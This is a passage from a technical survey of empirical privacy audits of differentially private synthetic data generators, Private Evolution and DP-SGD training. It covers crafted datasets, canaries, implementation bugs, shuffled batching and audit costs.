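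So a black-box audit of MST can be tight, and the earlier zeros at $\varepsilon = 1$ probably came from an unstable choice of threshold, as Ganev and colleagues argue. They did not repeat the test at $\varepsilon = 4$, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 0 to 3.22 in the 2024 study came from better access and how much from a weakness in the black-box procedure.

Small datasets help a black-box auditor because the privacy noise is large compared with the error from sampling synthetic rows. An auditor who sees the noisy counts directly has no sampling error, so this benefit doesn't apply. With three columns and a total $\mu$ of 0.45, each count gets noise with a standard deviation of about 3.85. In a dataset of 11 records, that is 35% of the total. Drawing 50 synthetic rows adds a further random error of at most 7 percentage points to the share of any value, so the auditor can still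 estimate the noisy counts well. With 1,001 records, the same noise is only 0.4% of the total, and the error from drawing 50 rows can be much larger than both the noise and the target's effect. The auditor would need about 400,000 synthetic rows to see the noisy counts as clearly as in the small case.

Ganev and colleagues also show how accounting can make an audit look looser than it is. The generators convert the claimed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ into another privacy measure before choosing the noise, and this conversion leads them to add more noise than the claim requires. A $\mu$ of 0.45 at $\delta = 0.01$ corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.80, and the measured 0.43 to about 0.75. Comparing 0.75 with the claimed 1 gives a gap of 0.25, four fifths of which comes from the conversion.

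Fixing the counts in advance leaves part of AIM untested, because AIM normally looks at the data to decide what to measure next. It does this with the exponential mechanism, which picks an option at random but favours those with high scores. To audit this step together with the noise, the auditor needs a single $\mu$ that covers both. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* proves one. If the logarithm of the probability ratio varies by at most $\nu$ across the possible choices, the selection satisfies μ-GDP with

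$$\mu = -2\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{e^{\nu/2}+1}\right).$$

For example, $\nu = 1$ gives a $\mu$ of 0.62. The squared $\mu$ values add up across all selections and measurements, even when the generator sets its budget allocation during the run. The paper presents a variant of AIM based on this result and what it describes as the first end-to-end audit of AIM.

### The bugs

Detecting the domain leak did not require crafted data. On the ordinary records, the query attack detected it in all 16 tests of the four leaking programs (two tables, two values of $\varepsilon$). The distance attack detected it in only seven and did little better than guessing in the other nine, where the query attack was almost always right. The distance attack works only if the generator comes close to copying the whole target record, so Annamalai and colleagues advise against using it to judge privacy.

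Two later papers examined this leak in more detail. *GroundHog* is a popular attack that summarises each column by figures such as its minimum, maximum and average. According to *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy* (2025), it may be better at detecting a leaked domain than at detecting flaws in the generator itself. *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025) tested spending part of the privacy budget on learning the domain. This fix reduced GroundHog to random guessing, even on worst-case targets, and made the synthetic data 2.5% to 8% less useful on average.

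Synthcity's DPWGAN had a second bug, which the domain leak had hidden. The library reused a fixed random seed so that users could reproduce their results, so the same data always produced the same output. The sample code didn't mention the seed. Crafted pairs with matching domains exposed the bug at once, because only the target could still change the output.

DataSynthesizer's PrivBayes also leaked more than it should when the domains matched. The white-box result of 4.62 was clearly above the claimed 4, but the black-box result of 4.35 was too variable to be convincing. Annamalai and colleagues suspect the cause is pre-processing steps that the privacy accounting ignores.

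The older version of this program had the wrong noise scale, and its true $\varepsilon$ was about twice the claimed value. A privacy researcher had already found the bug by reading the code, and the white-box audit detected it again only because the audit was tight. The results for Hazy's version suggest that the choice of neighbouring pair can determine whether a black-box audit catches such a bug. The black-box attack on that version recovered 35% of the claimed $\varepsilon$ with a new target and 66% with a repeated one. If a program leaked twice as much and the attack recovered the same shares of the true $\varepsilon$, the new target would give 69% of the claimed value and the program would pass, while the repeated target would give 132% and reveal the bug.

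The last bug was in NIST's DPWGAN, and the competition's experts had missed it. The program stops training when it has used up its privacy budget. For claims below 0.7, it calculates when to stop from the exact number of records, without adding noise, so it trains for different numbers of steps on two neighbouring datasets. The team found this by setting the batch size to 1. At claims of 0.1 and 0.4, the black-box attack gave 35.8 and 34.9. At claims of 1 and 4, where the program uses another accountant, there was no violation.

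Those huge figures show only that the attack was almost never wrong. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, an error-free attack on 2,000 runs would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 36.5 under the μ-GDP formula, however large the leak. The small datasets probably made this leak much easier to detect. As a rough rule, the privacy loss from training grows with the share of the data in each batch and with the square root of the number of steps. For the same privacy loss, going from two records to three would therefore allow about twice as many steps, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 would allow only 0.2% more.

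Both white-box attacks missed this bug, even though they used more information, because they targeted only the discriminator and the number of steps had more effect on the generator. An auditor with white-box access should therefore still run the black-box attacks.

Annamalai and colleagues reported the bugs to the developers in February 2024. By May, Hazy's library warned users when it read the domain from the data. Synthcity's developers had replied, but their latest version still had both bugs, and the other three programs had not changed. (In 2026, Cebere and colleagues examined the PrivBayes code in yet another library, dpmm.)

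### Six versions of PATE-GAN

The same three researchers audited another popular generator, PATE-GAN, with an even simpler pair of datasets. PATE-GAN divides the real records among several "teacher" networks, which vote on whether synthetic records look real. A "student" network learns from the noisy votes, and the generator network learns from the student. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) tested six versions, three of them by the method's original authors. One dataset held four copies of (0,0,0), and the other held the same four records plus one (1,1,1). The researchers ran each version 1,000 times per dataset and scored the last 400 runs.

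All six programs leaked more than their claimed $\varepsilon$ of 1 allows. The causes are hard to tell from this result alone, because the target brings in new values and four of the programs read the domain from the data. The team therefore repeated the audit with GroundHog on a real medical table and again found violations in all six. They took this as strong evidence of further bugs, but it is weaker evidence given the later finding that GroundHog is good at detecting leaked domains.

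Reading the code revealed 19 privacy violations across the six PATE-GAN implementations. One version used Python's "exclusive or" operator where the formula needed a power. In another, an indexing error gave every teacher the same records. The SmartNoise result is the hardest to explain, because that version's only known violation was an accounting error that overestimated $\varepsilon$, which should have made it more private than claimed. The team suggests that PATE-GAN's privacy analysis may differ from that of the method it builds on, so the fault could lie in the proof. None of the six implementations had been fixed by February 2025.

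### Private Evolution and whole users

Private Evolution generates text without training a model on private data. A server sends every participating user the same candidate texts. Each user's device votes for the candidates closest to the user's own texts, and the server receives only noisy totals. The server keeps the most popular candidates, asks a language model for more like them, and repeats. The differential privacy guarantee covers everything a user contributes, so neighbouring datasets differ by all of one user's data.

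Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, audited this method on Yelp reviews and Sentiment140 tweets. The bank held 8,192 candidates, and 1,000 ordinary users each took part with probability 0.1. The canary was a user with 64 texts, each voting for its five nearest candidates. The canary was absent from one dataset, and in the other it took part with probability 0.1, like everyone else. The auditor could replace 64 candidates (about 1% of the bank) with probes designed to attract the canary's votes. The team simulated a million runs per dataset. For each attack, they tested five canaries and reported the highest lower bound, corrected for having tried five. The proven $\varepsilon$ was 1.695.

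| Canary | Probes | Yelp | Sentiment140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real user | None | 0.268 | 0.252 |
| Real user | Paraphrases that few other users would vote for | 0.560 | 0.682 |
| Random strings | Other random strings, chosen at random | 1.049 | 1.052 |
| Random strings | Random strings that concentrate the canary's votes | 1.110 | 1.088 |

Random strings work well because almost no real user's text resembles them, so the probes get votes only from the canary. This has the same effect as removing the other records from a small dataset, even though the data still includes 1,000 other users.

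The remaining gap between 1.1 and 1.695 is probably almost all statistical. The outputs that show a leak of 1.695 occur about 53 times in a million runs when the canary is eligible and 8 times when it is absent, too rarely to give a useful bound. If a canary used its full voting weight on probes that nobody else votes for, an ideal audit with a million runs and the same confidence level would typically report about 1.0, and the best of five such canaries would give a slightly higher value. The audit with random strings has already reached that level.

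Aketi and colleagues conclude that attacks with natural text stay well below the theoretical limit, but this depends on the bank of candidates. When the language model saw three public examples before writing the candidates, the best paraphrase attack on the tweets reached 0.932, not far below the 1.063 for random strings.

### Synthetic emails

Random strings make poor canaries when a language model is trained on the private data and then generates the synthetic text. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) found that the more improbable a canary is, the less it influences the synthetic text, because the model rarely generates anything like it. Its solution, which *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) also describes, is a hybrid canary. The beginning resembles ordinary text, so the model is likely to generate something similar, and the end is improbable enough to leave a strong trace in the model.

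Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, instead had a language model write the canaries at a high "temperature", a setting that makes the wording more random. They fine-tuned Google's language model Gemma3 12B on about 466,000 emails from the energy company Enron, with 3,000 canaries inserted ten times each, and held back another 3,000 canaries for comparison. They then generated 100,000 synthetic emails.

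Their attack trains a second copy of the original model on the synthetic emails and checks whether this makes a canary more probable. The comparison is with an earlier attack that counts pairs of neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words) in the synthetic text:

| Canary | Estimated μ, token pairs | Estimated μ, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model, temperature 2 | 0.161 | 2.501 |
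| Hybrid | 0.266 | 2.037 |
| Real Enron emails | 0.225 | 1.448 |
| Random tokens | 0.200 | 0.609 |

Each figure is the highest estimate over many thresholds on the same canaries, so it is too high on average. With 3,000 canaries in each group, even a useless attack could easily score 0.1 or 0.2. Most of the results for token pairs may therefore be due to chance, but chance can't explain those for the second model. Scores were much lower with three copies of each canary instead of ten, and no type of canary then scored above 0.70.

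As with tables, the synthetic output reveals less than the model does. When Mitchell and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned model directly, they identified the highest-temperature canaries perfectly.

These results are for a model trained without differential privacy, so there is no claimed $\varepsilon$ to compare them with. The team also trained a smaller model with DP-SGD, but with so little noise that the proven $\mu$ was about 13,000. Even if each email took part in only five training steps, $\mu$ would be about 572. They audited this model directly, not through synthetic text. Only the canaries written by a language model gave an estimate of $\mu$ above 1.35, the level at which an attacker can detect 75% of the canaries with a 25% false positive rate.

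## Model training audited on crafted, sampled and full datasets

The first tight audit of DP-SGD needed a dataset that the auditor had crafted entirely. Later audits were nearly as tight on ordinary training data because they gave the auditor other advantages, such as seeing every training step. These experiments also show how much a small dataset alone contributes to tightness.

### Six attackers and one crafted dataset

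In 2021, *Adversary Instantiation* compared six attackers of increasing power on models trained on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and Purchase (shopping records). The weakest attacker adds a random record to the training data, looks only at the finished model, and guesses that the record was included if the model's error on it is low. On CIFAR-10 with a claimed ε of 4, this attacker flagged 1.7% of the models trained with the record and 0.2% of those trained without it. The empirical ε was 0.31.

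Much of that shortfall comes from statistical uncertainty. Putting the two observed rates directly into the formula gives 2.1. But 0.2% of 1,000 runs is only two false positives, and accounting for sampling error with so few events lowers the bound to 0.31. On MNIST, the attacker did hardly better than chance. The paper suggests that the digits look so alike that adding one more barely changes the model.

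The second attacker alters an image until a set of imitation models gets it badly wrong, then adds that image to the training data. The third also sees every intermediate model, which helped only slightly. The fourth supplies a new record at every step, computed so that training on it changes the model's error on a separate test record as much as possible. On Purchase with a claimed ε of 2, this raised the result from 0.25 to 0.37.

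The fifth attacker finds the parameters that move least early in training and directly inserts a gradient of length $C$, the clipping bound, that pushes half of them up and half down. It then checks whether the two halves have moved apart. At a claimed ε of 1, the audit measured 0.3, which the paper calls almost tight. The gap between claimed and measured ε widened at larger claimed values.

The sixth attacker inserts the same gradient into the crafted dataset described earlier, whose other records have no gradient. At a claimed ε of 4, the audit gave an ε of 3.6.

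Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that earlier auditing on ordinary data gave low estimates of ε because the attack was poor, not because such data protected people from an attacker who sees every step. For CIFAR-10 with a claimed ε of 8, they put the earlier estimate at below 1 and raised it to 5.80.

### Measuring one step at a time

Instead of training thousands of models and scoring each one once, Nasr and colleagues scored every step of training. Their main audit works like this:

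1. Draw two random batches from the ordinary data. For each batch, clip the gradients, add them up and add the usual noise.
2. Add a canary gradient to the second total. The canary has length $C$ and lies entirely in one parameter.
3. Measure how far each noisy total points in the canary's direction.
4. Update the model with the first total, and repeat.

If the auditor rescales the scores so that the canary contributes 1, they centre on 0 without the canary and on 1 with it. The ordinary gradients hardly affect the scores because they point mostly in other directions. The model never trains on the canary, so the audit doesn't reduce its accuracy. The whole audit takes about as much compute as two training runs.

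The auditor then counts errors over all the steps and uses the μ-GDP formula to get a lower bound on $\mu$ for a single step. If the noise has a standard deviation of $C$, the true $\mu$ of a step is 1, and with 2,500 scores of each kind the lower bound would typically be about 0.90. A privacy accountant then calculates an ε for the whole training run from this lower bound, the number of steps and the share of records in each batch.

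| Claimed ε | CIFAR-10 | Purchase | Random pixels and labels | CIFAR-10, general formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 3.54 | 3.14 | 1.37 |
| 8 | 5.80 | 6.40 | 7.14 | 3.63 |
| 16 | 11.14 | 12.42 | 13.14 | 5.25 |

These figures use Clopper-Pearson bounds and, for CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet network. The Bayesian method gave 7.09 on CIFAR-10 at a claimed ε of 8. The random dataset has as many records as CIFAR-10, so this kind of audit does not require particular data or a small dataset. The last column shows that the μ-GDP formula accounts for less than half of the rise from below 1 to 5.80. The rest presumably comes from the new canary and from scoring each step.

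The final calculation assumes that the program draws its batches at random as the accountant expects. Nasr and colleagues warn that their audit would probably miss a fault in the sampling. The method also needs each step to leak enough to detect on its own. If every batch holds the whole dataset and 2,500 steps together give a $\mu$ of 2, each step has a $\mu$ of only 0.04, and the 2,500 scores of each kind would usually give a lower bound of zero.

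An attacker who sees every training step but can insert only a record, not a gradient, has to find a record with a suitable gradient. Nasr and colleagues adjusted an image until its gradient was nearly at right angles to the average gradient of the training data. With the Wide ResNet, the lower bound on ε stayed close to the claimed value for ε below 10, but with a simpler network it was clearly lower. Scoring only the first 250 steps gave a higher bound than scoring all 2,500, because the record's influence weakened during training.

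The audited ε fell sharply when the auditor saw only finished models. At a claimed ε of 8, comparing 1,000 models trained with a canary image to 1,000 trained without it gave an audited ε of about 1.6 for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, and much less with other data or networks. The auditor found no leakage on random pixels and labels, although the step-by-step audit of the same data had given 7.14.

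Without added noise, the canary image can leave a strong trace in a finished model. When Nasr and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with clipping but no noise, they got estimates between 23.4 and 41.0, where the maximum measurable with 2,000 models was 44.0. They could not determine how much of the shortfall with noise came from hiding the intermediate models and how much came from the random batches, whose effect the μ-GDP formula only approximates.

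### The same audit on 100, 1,000 and 25,000 records

Annamalai and De Cristofaro removed the random batches and varied the number of records. In each audit, the auditor again saw only finished models but could choose the initial parameters. These came from training the model without privacy on similar data, which shrinks the gradients of the ordinary records.

They split each training set in two. One half, 30,000 digits or 25,000 photographs, served as the private data, and the other half was for crafting the starting parameters. The digits needed only five passes over the spare half. For the photographs, they first made 300 passes over CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes, and then 100 over the spare half. Every private training step used all the private data. The target was a blank image, and each audit compared 100 models trained with it and 100 trained without it. The results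 below are averages of five audits at a claimed ε of 10:

| Data | 100 records | 1,000 records | All records | All records, random starting parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.41 | 7.21 | 6.48 | 3.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.01 | 6.95 | 4.96 | 0.69 |

Crafting the starting parameters affected the audit result more than shrinking the dataset did. On CIFAR-10, crafting them raised the result by 4.27. Cutting the data from 25,000 records to 1,000 added another 1.99, and cutting it further to 100 added almost nothing.

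The drop on MNIST is 0.73, which may be due to chance. For a Gaussian mechanism with a true ε of 10 at a δ of $10^{-5}$, a perfect attack with 100 runs per dataset and a threshold fixed in advance would typically give an estimate of about 6.3, and this estimate would vary by about 1 from audit to audit. (Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose the best threshold on the runs they scored, which raises the figures somewhat.) Two averages of five audits would then often differ by 0.7 through chance alone. The drop on CIFAR-10 is too large to dismiss in this way. Annamalai and De Cristofaro likewise conclude that dataset size matters for CIFAR-10 and not much for MNIST.

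The same calculation shows that the results for 1,000 records are about as high as 200 models could be expected to give, so those audits may already have been capturing all the leakage. It also explains the results at a claimed ε of 1, which were 0.08 on MNIST and 0.00 on CIFAR-10 with the full datasets, because even a perfect attack would usually detect no leakage at that level with so few models.

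Annamalai and De Cristofaro believe that larger datasets bring more noise, which hides the target. Their set-up supports this explanation. They scaled the learning rate with the number of records, so each record's influence on the model and the effect of the deliberately added noise stayed the same at every dataset size. Only the number of other records changed, and with it the intrinsic noise from their gradients.

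The scaling also made the small-data models learn more slowly. In each step, 1,000 photographs could move the parameters at most a twenty-fifth as far as 25,000 could. A model that stays near its starting point gives almost the same gradients in every run, so slower learning may explain part of the small samples' advantage. An audit of 1,000 records at the usual learning rate might give a lower result.

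Annamalai and De Cristofaro found that dataset size and the clipping bound made little difference when DP-SGD trained only the last layer of a network. They took a network already trained on public images and fitted its last layer to CIFAR-10, using 1,000 models per audit. At a claimed ε of 10, they got 9.33 with crafted starting parameters and 9.19 with random ones, though the paper's introduction gives 8.30 and 7.69 for the same experiment. With that many models, a perfect attack with a threshold fixed in advance would typically give about 8.3, so the choice of threshold probably inflated the 9.33 and 9.19 figures somewhat.

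They attribute the result to the simplicity of the task. Fitting one layer is a form of logistic regression, where the error has no separate local minima in which different runs could end up. Many organisations train private models this way because it gives better accuracy for the same privacy guarantee.

### Crafted gradients and final models

An auditor who sees only the final model can still get a tight result from full-size data by inserting canary gradients. Cebere and colleagues (2024) fixed every canary gradient before training began, then measured how far the one parameter carrying the canary had moved by the end. They assumed that the attacker knew which records were in each batch, so only the intermediate models were hidden.

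Each experiment inserted the canary 250 times, spread over 250, 1,250 or 6,250 steps. The standard proof gives the same ε for all three, because it assumes the attacker sees every step and can ignore steps without the canary. With an insertion at every step, the audit of large image models matched the proven bound. Hiding the intermediate models therefore gives no extra protection to a record used at every step.

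With gaps between insertions, the audit fell short of the bound, and it fell further short as the gaps grew. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that each step adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to the chosen parameter and that the other records don't react to the canary. If the canary enters every $k$ steps, its 250 pushes add up to $250C$, while the noise from all $250k$ steps has a standard deviation of $\sigma C\sqrt{250k}$. Dividing one by the other gives

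$$\mu = \frac{\sqrt{250}}{\sigma\sqrt{k}}.$$

An insertion every fifth step left 45% of the available $\mu$, and one every twenty-fifth step left 20%. The attack still did much better than one based on the model's error on a mislabelled image.

In the artificial one-parameter model described earlier, a cleverer attack could recover the rest if the batch was large relative to the noise. Cebere and colleagues tracked the leakage for 25 steps after a single insertion, with batches of 1 to 16 records. Where the leakage fell, it settled at a constant level above zero. Researchers have proved that the leakage from an early step keeps shrinking towards zero when the error surface has no separate valleys. The one-parameter model shows that no such result can hold for neural networks in general.

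Annamalai's artificial loss function is a different counterexample. It works with random batches and stores the evidence in the model itself, which is a single number. The number's tens, hundreds and thousands hold a running total of the evidence that the target was present, and the remainder holds the latest noisy gradient. At each step, the loss function extracts both parts, computes how much more likely the latest gradient is with the target than without it, adds that evidence to the total and erases the remainder. The final number then contains all the evidence an attacker could have gathered by watching every step.

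This audit needs a huge dataset. Clipping limits each record's gradient to 1, so the loss function has to be designed so that many records' gradients add up to any entry in the hundreds or thousands. Random batch sizes also make the entries vary. Suppose an entry of 1,000 is the sum of equal contributions from the records in an average batch. If that batch holds 100 records, its size varies by about 10, so the entry varies by about 100. With 100 million records per batch, the entry varies by only about 0.1.

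Annamalai therefore compared a dataset of 10 billion zeros with the same dataset plus a single 1. With 5,000 runs on each, the estimates of ε matched the proven values of 1, 2, 4 and 10. The computation ran on one 12-core machine, presumably because identical records have identical gradients, so the program can calculate one gradient and multiply it by the number of records. These datasets are as artificial as ten rows of zeros, but a small dataset would have hidden the leak here.

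Neither artificial construction shows that real networks behave this way.

### Replacing a record instead of adding one

The audits above add or remove a record. At ICLR 2026, Pradhan and colleagues presented audits that replace one record with another.

Replacing a record can change the sum of gradients by $2C$, twice as much as adding or removing one, because the original record can contribute a gradient of length $C$ in one direction and its replacement a gradient of length $C$ in the opposite direction. When every batch contains the whole dataset, this doubles $\mu$. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, increasing $\mu$ from 1 to 2 raises ε from 4.4 to 10. ε more than doubles because δ stays fixed, whereas the simple conversion between the two guarantees allows δ to grow.

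Pradhan and colleagues first tested a fully crafted pair in which the other records contribute no gradient. Unlike *Adversary Instantiation*, they kept the noise from steps in which the target was absent. Over 25,000 runs of 500 steps, the audit was tight against the replace-one bound. They then turned to ordinary data, training 2,500 models per audit:

| Data | Records | What DP-SGD or its variant trained | Inserted gradients | Inserted records |
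|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | Last layer of an image model | Close to the replace-one bound | Above the add/remove bound with large batches |
| SST-2 (sentences labelled by sentiment) | 5,000 | One layer on top of a language model | Close to the replace-one bound | Above the add/remove bound |
| Purchase100 | 50,000 | A whole small network | Close to the replace-one bound | Below the add/remove bound |

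For the inserted records, the researchers chose a target that was difficult for an ordinary model and looked for a replacement whose gradient pointed in the opposite direction. Sometimes changing the target's label was enough. An attacker who can poison one record before training could do the same.

The attack failed only on the largest dataset (last column), but dataset size may not be the reason. That dataset was also the only one on which Pradhan and colleagues trained a whole network from random starting parameters, and they used a different optimiser for it. They attribute the failure to the starting parameters, the optimiser and the random batches. Inserted gradients succeeded at all three sizes, which fits this explanation because those gradients keep the same length and direction however training goes.

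The audits also weakened as the share of records in each batch fell. When each batch contained one in sixteen of the records, the estimates were still rising at 2,500 models, so the reported values probably understate the leakage.

### Shuffled batches

The standard proof for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch independently with a fixed probability. Many programs shuffle the data and work through it in batches of equal size, which is faster, but still report the ε for Poisson sampling. A step-by-step audit like that of Nasr and colleagues would not detect this mismatch, because it relies on the accountant to calculate the effect of sampling.

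In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues presented the first audit of shuffled training in February 2026. They began with a simplified version that adds up numbers instead of gradients and publishes a noisy total for each batch. They used a dataset in which the target record is +1 and every other record is −1, and a neighbouring dataset that replaces the target with 0. Other researchers had conjectured that this pair is the worst case for shuffling.

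Suppose there are 100 batches of one record each and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Compared with the usual total of −1, the batch with the target is higher by 2 and the batch with the zero is higher by 1. The attacker doesn't know which batch to look at, and the largest of 100 noise values is typically about 1.25. A rise of 1 is therefore hard to tell apart from noise in the other batches, but a rise of 2 usually stands out. Under shuffling, the target also appears exactly once in every pass over the data. With Poisson sampling at the same average batch size, it would be absent from about 37% of passes.

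To make the best possible guess, the auditor computes how likely the published totals are under each dataset, averaging over every batch that might hold the target. This is manageable only because the other records are identical. If they all differed, the auditor would have to consider every possible order. With 100 records and a billion observations, the audit gave:

| Noise (standard deviation) | ε under Poisson sampling | Empirical ε under shuffling |
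|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.49 | 8.96 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 4.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.44 |

They next took 101 combinations of noise, number of batches and number of passes from two published projects on private training. In about two thirds of them, the empirical ε was substantially higher than the ε for Poisson sampling. These are some of the largest gaps for each dataset:

| Training data in the published project | Records | Reported ε | Empirical ε |
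|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (language) | 400,000 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| QNLI (language) | 100,000 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Places-365 (photographs) | 1.8 million | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60,000 | 6.24 | 6.39 |

The first row did not require 400,000 sentences because all but one of the batches have the same exact total. The batch size therefore cancels out, and the calculation needs only 781 noisy totals for each of the 50 passes. The audit used 10 million observations, which limits the maximum auditable ε to 14 or 15, so the true values for MNLI and Places-365 could be higher.

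These figures apply to the published settings on the worst known data, not to the trained models themselves. Annamalai and colleagues also audited real training with DP-SGD, on samples of 10,000 records from CIFAR-10, Purchase-100 and a set of clothing images. The strongest attacker sets every gradient in the dataset, a weaker one sets the target's gradient and one other in each batch, and the weakest sets only the target's. With large batches or weaker attackers, the measured privacy loss under shuffling was much closer to the Poisson bound, and audits by the weakest attacker were loose. The guarantee must still hold against the strongest attacker, so the ε reported for Poisson sampling is not a valid bound for shuffled training.

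Private training leaks more when a program shuffles only part of the data, or forms the batches first and then shuffles their order. At a reported ε of 0.1, partial shuffling gave an empirical ε of 0.29 and batch shuffling gave 1.00. Annamalai and colleagues found these variants in 2.6% of public code repositories for non-private training, and programmers often build private training on such code.

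### What can take the place of a small dataset

An auditor using a full dataset can look at every update, insert gradients, or choose the starting parameters. Each of these gives the hypothetical attacker a power that only some real attackers have.

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model and exchange updates as they go, so an attacker could realistically see every update. A participant may also be able to send any gradient it likes. The audits by Nasr and colleagues therefore describe a threat that such a system could face, with natural data and a useful model. If a hospital trains a model on its own computers and publishes only the result, an outsider can neither see the updates nor insert gradients, so these audits overstate what an outsider could do to its patients.

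Auditing with inserted gradients works even when the auditor sees only the final model, but in central training people contribute records rather than gradients. Cebere and colleagues point to research on "privacy backdoors" that partly addresses this limitation. Someone who designs both the network and its starting parameters can make a chosen record produce a gradient almost entirely in one parameter throughout training. This makes the attack possible with a real record, but only if the victim uses the attacker's network.

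Audits that craft the model's starting parameters rely on weaker assumptions. Many developers download a model that someone else has trained and fit it to their private data, so an outsider often chooses the starting point. The models that Annamalai and De Cristofaro audited this way stayed accurate. The attacker needed the finished model, one record and plenty of data similar to the private data. On the full CIFAR-10 set, the audit recovered only half of the claimed ε. Their audits also used the whole dataset in every training step, which few real projects do.

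Nobody has yet achieved a tight audit using random batches, an ordinary loss function, a single inserted record and access to only the final model. Annamalai and De Cristofaro list this as an open question. The figure of about 1.6 at a claimed ε of 8 comes from such a setting, and the gap could reflect real protection or an attack that can be improved.

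## How the cost grows with dataset size, and audits that use one run

Most tight audits of trained models took hundreds or thousands of training runs. That is practical for a small image network, but not for a model that takes weeks to train once. An auditor can reduce the computation either by shrinking the dataset until each run takes almost no time, or by keeping the full dataset, planting many canaries in it and running the program once.

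### Pairs, runs and time per run

The time an audit takes is roughly a product of three factors:

$$\text{total time} = \text{pairs tried} \times \text{runs per pair} \times \text{time per run}.$$

The number of possible pairs of neighbouring datasets grows exponentially with the number of records, but few auditors try them all. The fixed patterns of Ding and colleagues give at most seven pairs at any length, and an auditor who can work out the worst case needs only one pair.

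The number of runs per pair depends mostly on how large an ε the auditor hopes to certify, and at what confidence. The number of records doesn't appear in those formulas, but it can matter indirectly when the other records' contributions change from run to run and make the target's harder to detect. In the earlier noisy sum, for example, the auditor needed about 250 times as many runs with 1,000 other records as with none.

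Time per run almost always grows with the size of the dataset. Most programs have to read every record at least once, and DP-SGD computes a gradient for each record in each batch. Extra columns can add more time than extra rows. A generator that compares every pair of columns handles 3 pairs in a three-column table and 55 in an eleven-column one. If each column has ten possible values, a table of counts has 100 cells for two columns and 1,000 for three.

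If the runs needed and the time per run both grow in proportion to the number of records, the total grows with its square.

Annamalai and colleagues reported how long their 10,000 runs took for four of the synthetic data generators they audited, on a server with 32 processor cores:

| Program | 10,000 runs on 32 cores | Core time per run |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes (Hazy) | 35 minutes | 6.7 seconds |
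| PrivBayes (DataSynthesizer) | 3 hours 24 minutes | 39 seconds |
| DPWGAN (NIST) | 4 hours 8 minutes | 48 seconds |
| MST (NIST) | 14 hours 18 minutes | 165 seconds |

The times in the last column for the two PrivBayes versions were measured on single runs with a cut-down census table. The other two entries are calculated from the totals, assuming all 32 cores were busy throughout. On a single core, the MST audit would have taken 19 days.

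The two PrivBayes versions implement the same algorithm, but one takes nearly six times as long as the other, so implementation can affect running time as much as a sixfold change in dataset size.

Searching for a revealing record in a natural dataset adds running time that a crafted pair avoids. At MST's speed, the team's 6,400 trial runs for this search would take about nine more hours, bringing the total to 23 and a half hours.

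The study gives no separate times for the two-record pairs, so it doesn't show how much time they saved. For a rough idea, take a hypothetical program that needs one millisecond per record. The table gives the time for 10,000 runs on one core, first with no other costs and then with one second of start-up time in every run:

| Records (hypothetical) | Time per run | 10,000 runs | 10,000 runs with start-up |
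|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.004 seconds | 40 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 second | 2.8 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 11.6 days | 11.7 days |
| 10 million | 2.8 hours | 3.2 years | 3.2 years |

Because of start-up time, cutting the dataset from 1,000 records to four only halves the total time, instead of reducing it by a factor of 250. The table also assumes that 10,000 runs are enough at every size. If the other records hide the target as they do in the noisy sum, more runs are needed, and the time for 1,000 records rises from 2.8 hours to about 29 days.

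### An audit of published graphs

The three factors behave differently when the data are a graph, a set of vertices joined by edges, such as people and their friendships. One vertex can have thousands of edges, so a single person's data can make up a large share of even a big dataset. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* audits PrivDPR, which publishes a synthetic version of a private graph. PrivDPR trains a neural network with noisy gradients to estimate each vertex's importance, then draws edges at random according to scores derived from the training. Its claimed guarantee, with ε = 0.1 and δ = $10^{-5}$, covers any change to the edges of one vertex.

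The audit has four steps:

1. Build a pair of neighbouring graphs by choosing a vertex and removing its edges.
2. Run the program on both graphs and summarise each output by several statistics, such as the number of edges or the largest number of edges at any vertex.
3. For each statistic, choose the threshold and direction that best separate the two sets of outputs.
4. Run the program again on both graphs, count errors on the fresh outputs, and compute a lower bound on ε with 99% confidence.

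The third step is harder for graphs than for trained models. The obvious measurement for a model is its error on the canary, but no single number fully describes how two graphs differ.

The simplest pair consists of a star, whose only edges join one central vertex to all the others, and the same graph with those edges removed. PrivDPR consistently published a graph with edges for the star and an edgeless graph for the edgeless input, so a single output was enough to tell the two inputs apart.

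A defender of the program could object that nobody publishes a graph with no edges. The auditors therefore tried six pairs that avoid this case:

| Pair | Vertices | Edges before | Edges after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star with one extra edge | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| The same, joined to a random graph | 1,998 | 26,099 | 25,100 | 3.8% |
| Two hubs with the same neighbours | 1,001 | 1,999 | 1,000 | 50% |
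| The same, joined to a random graph | 1,999 | 27,007 | 25,952 | 3.9% |
| Network of retweets | 9,765 | 10,324 | 1,111 | 89% |
| Anybeat, a music-based social network | 12,645 | 67,053 | 58,348 | 13% |

In the third and fourth pairs, removing the edges leaves the graph connected. For the two real networks, the auditors removed the edges of the vertex that had the most edges.

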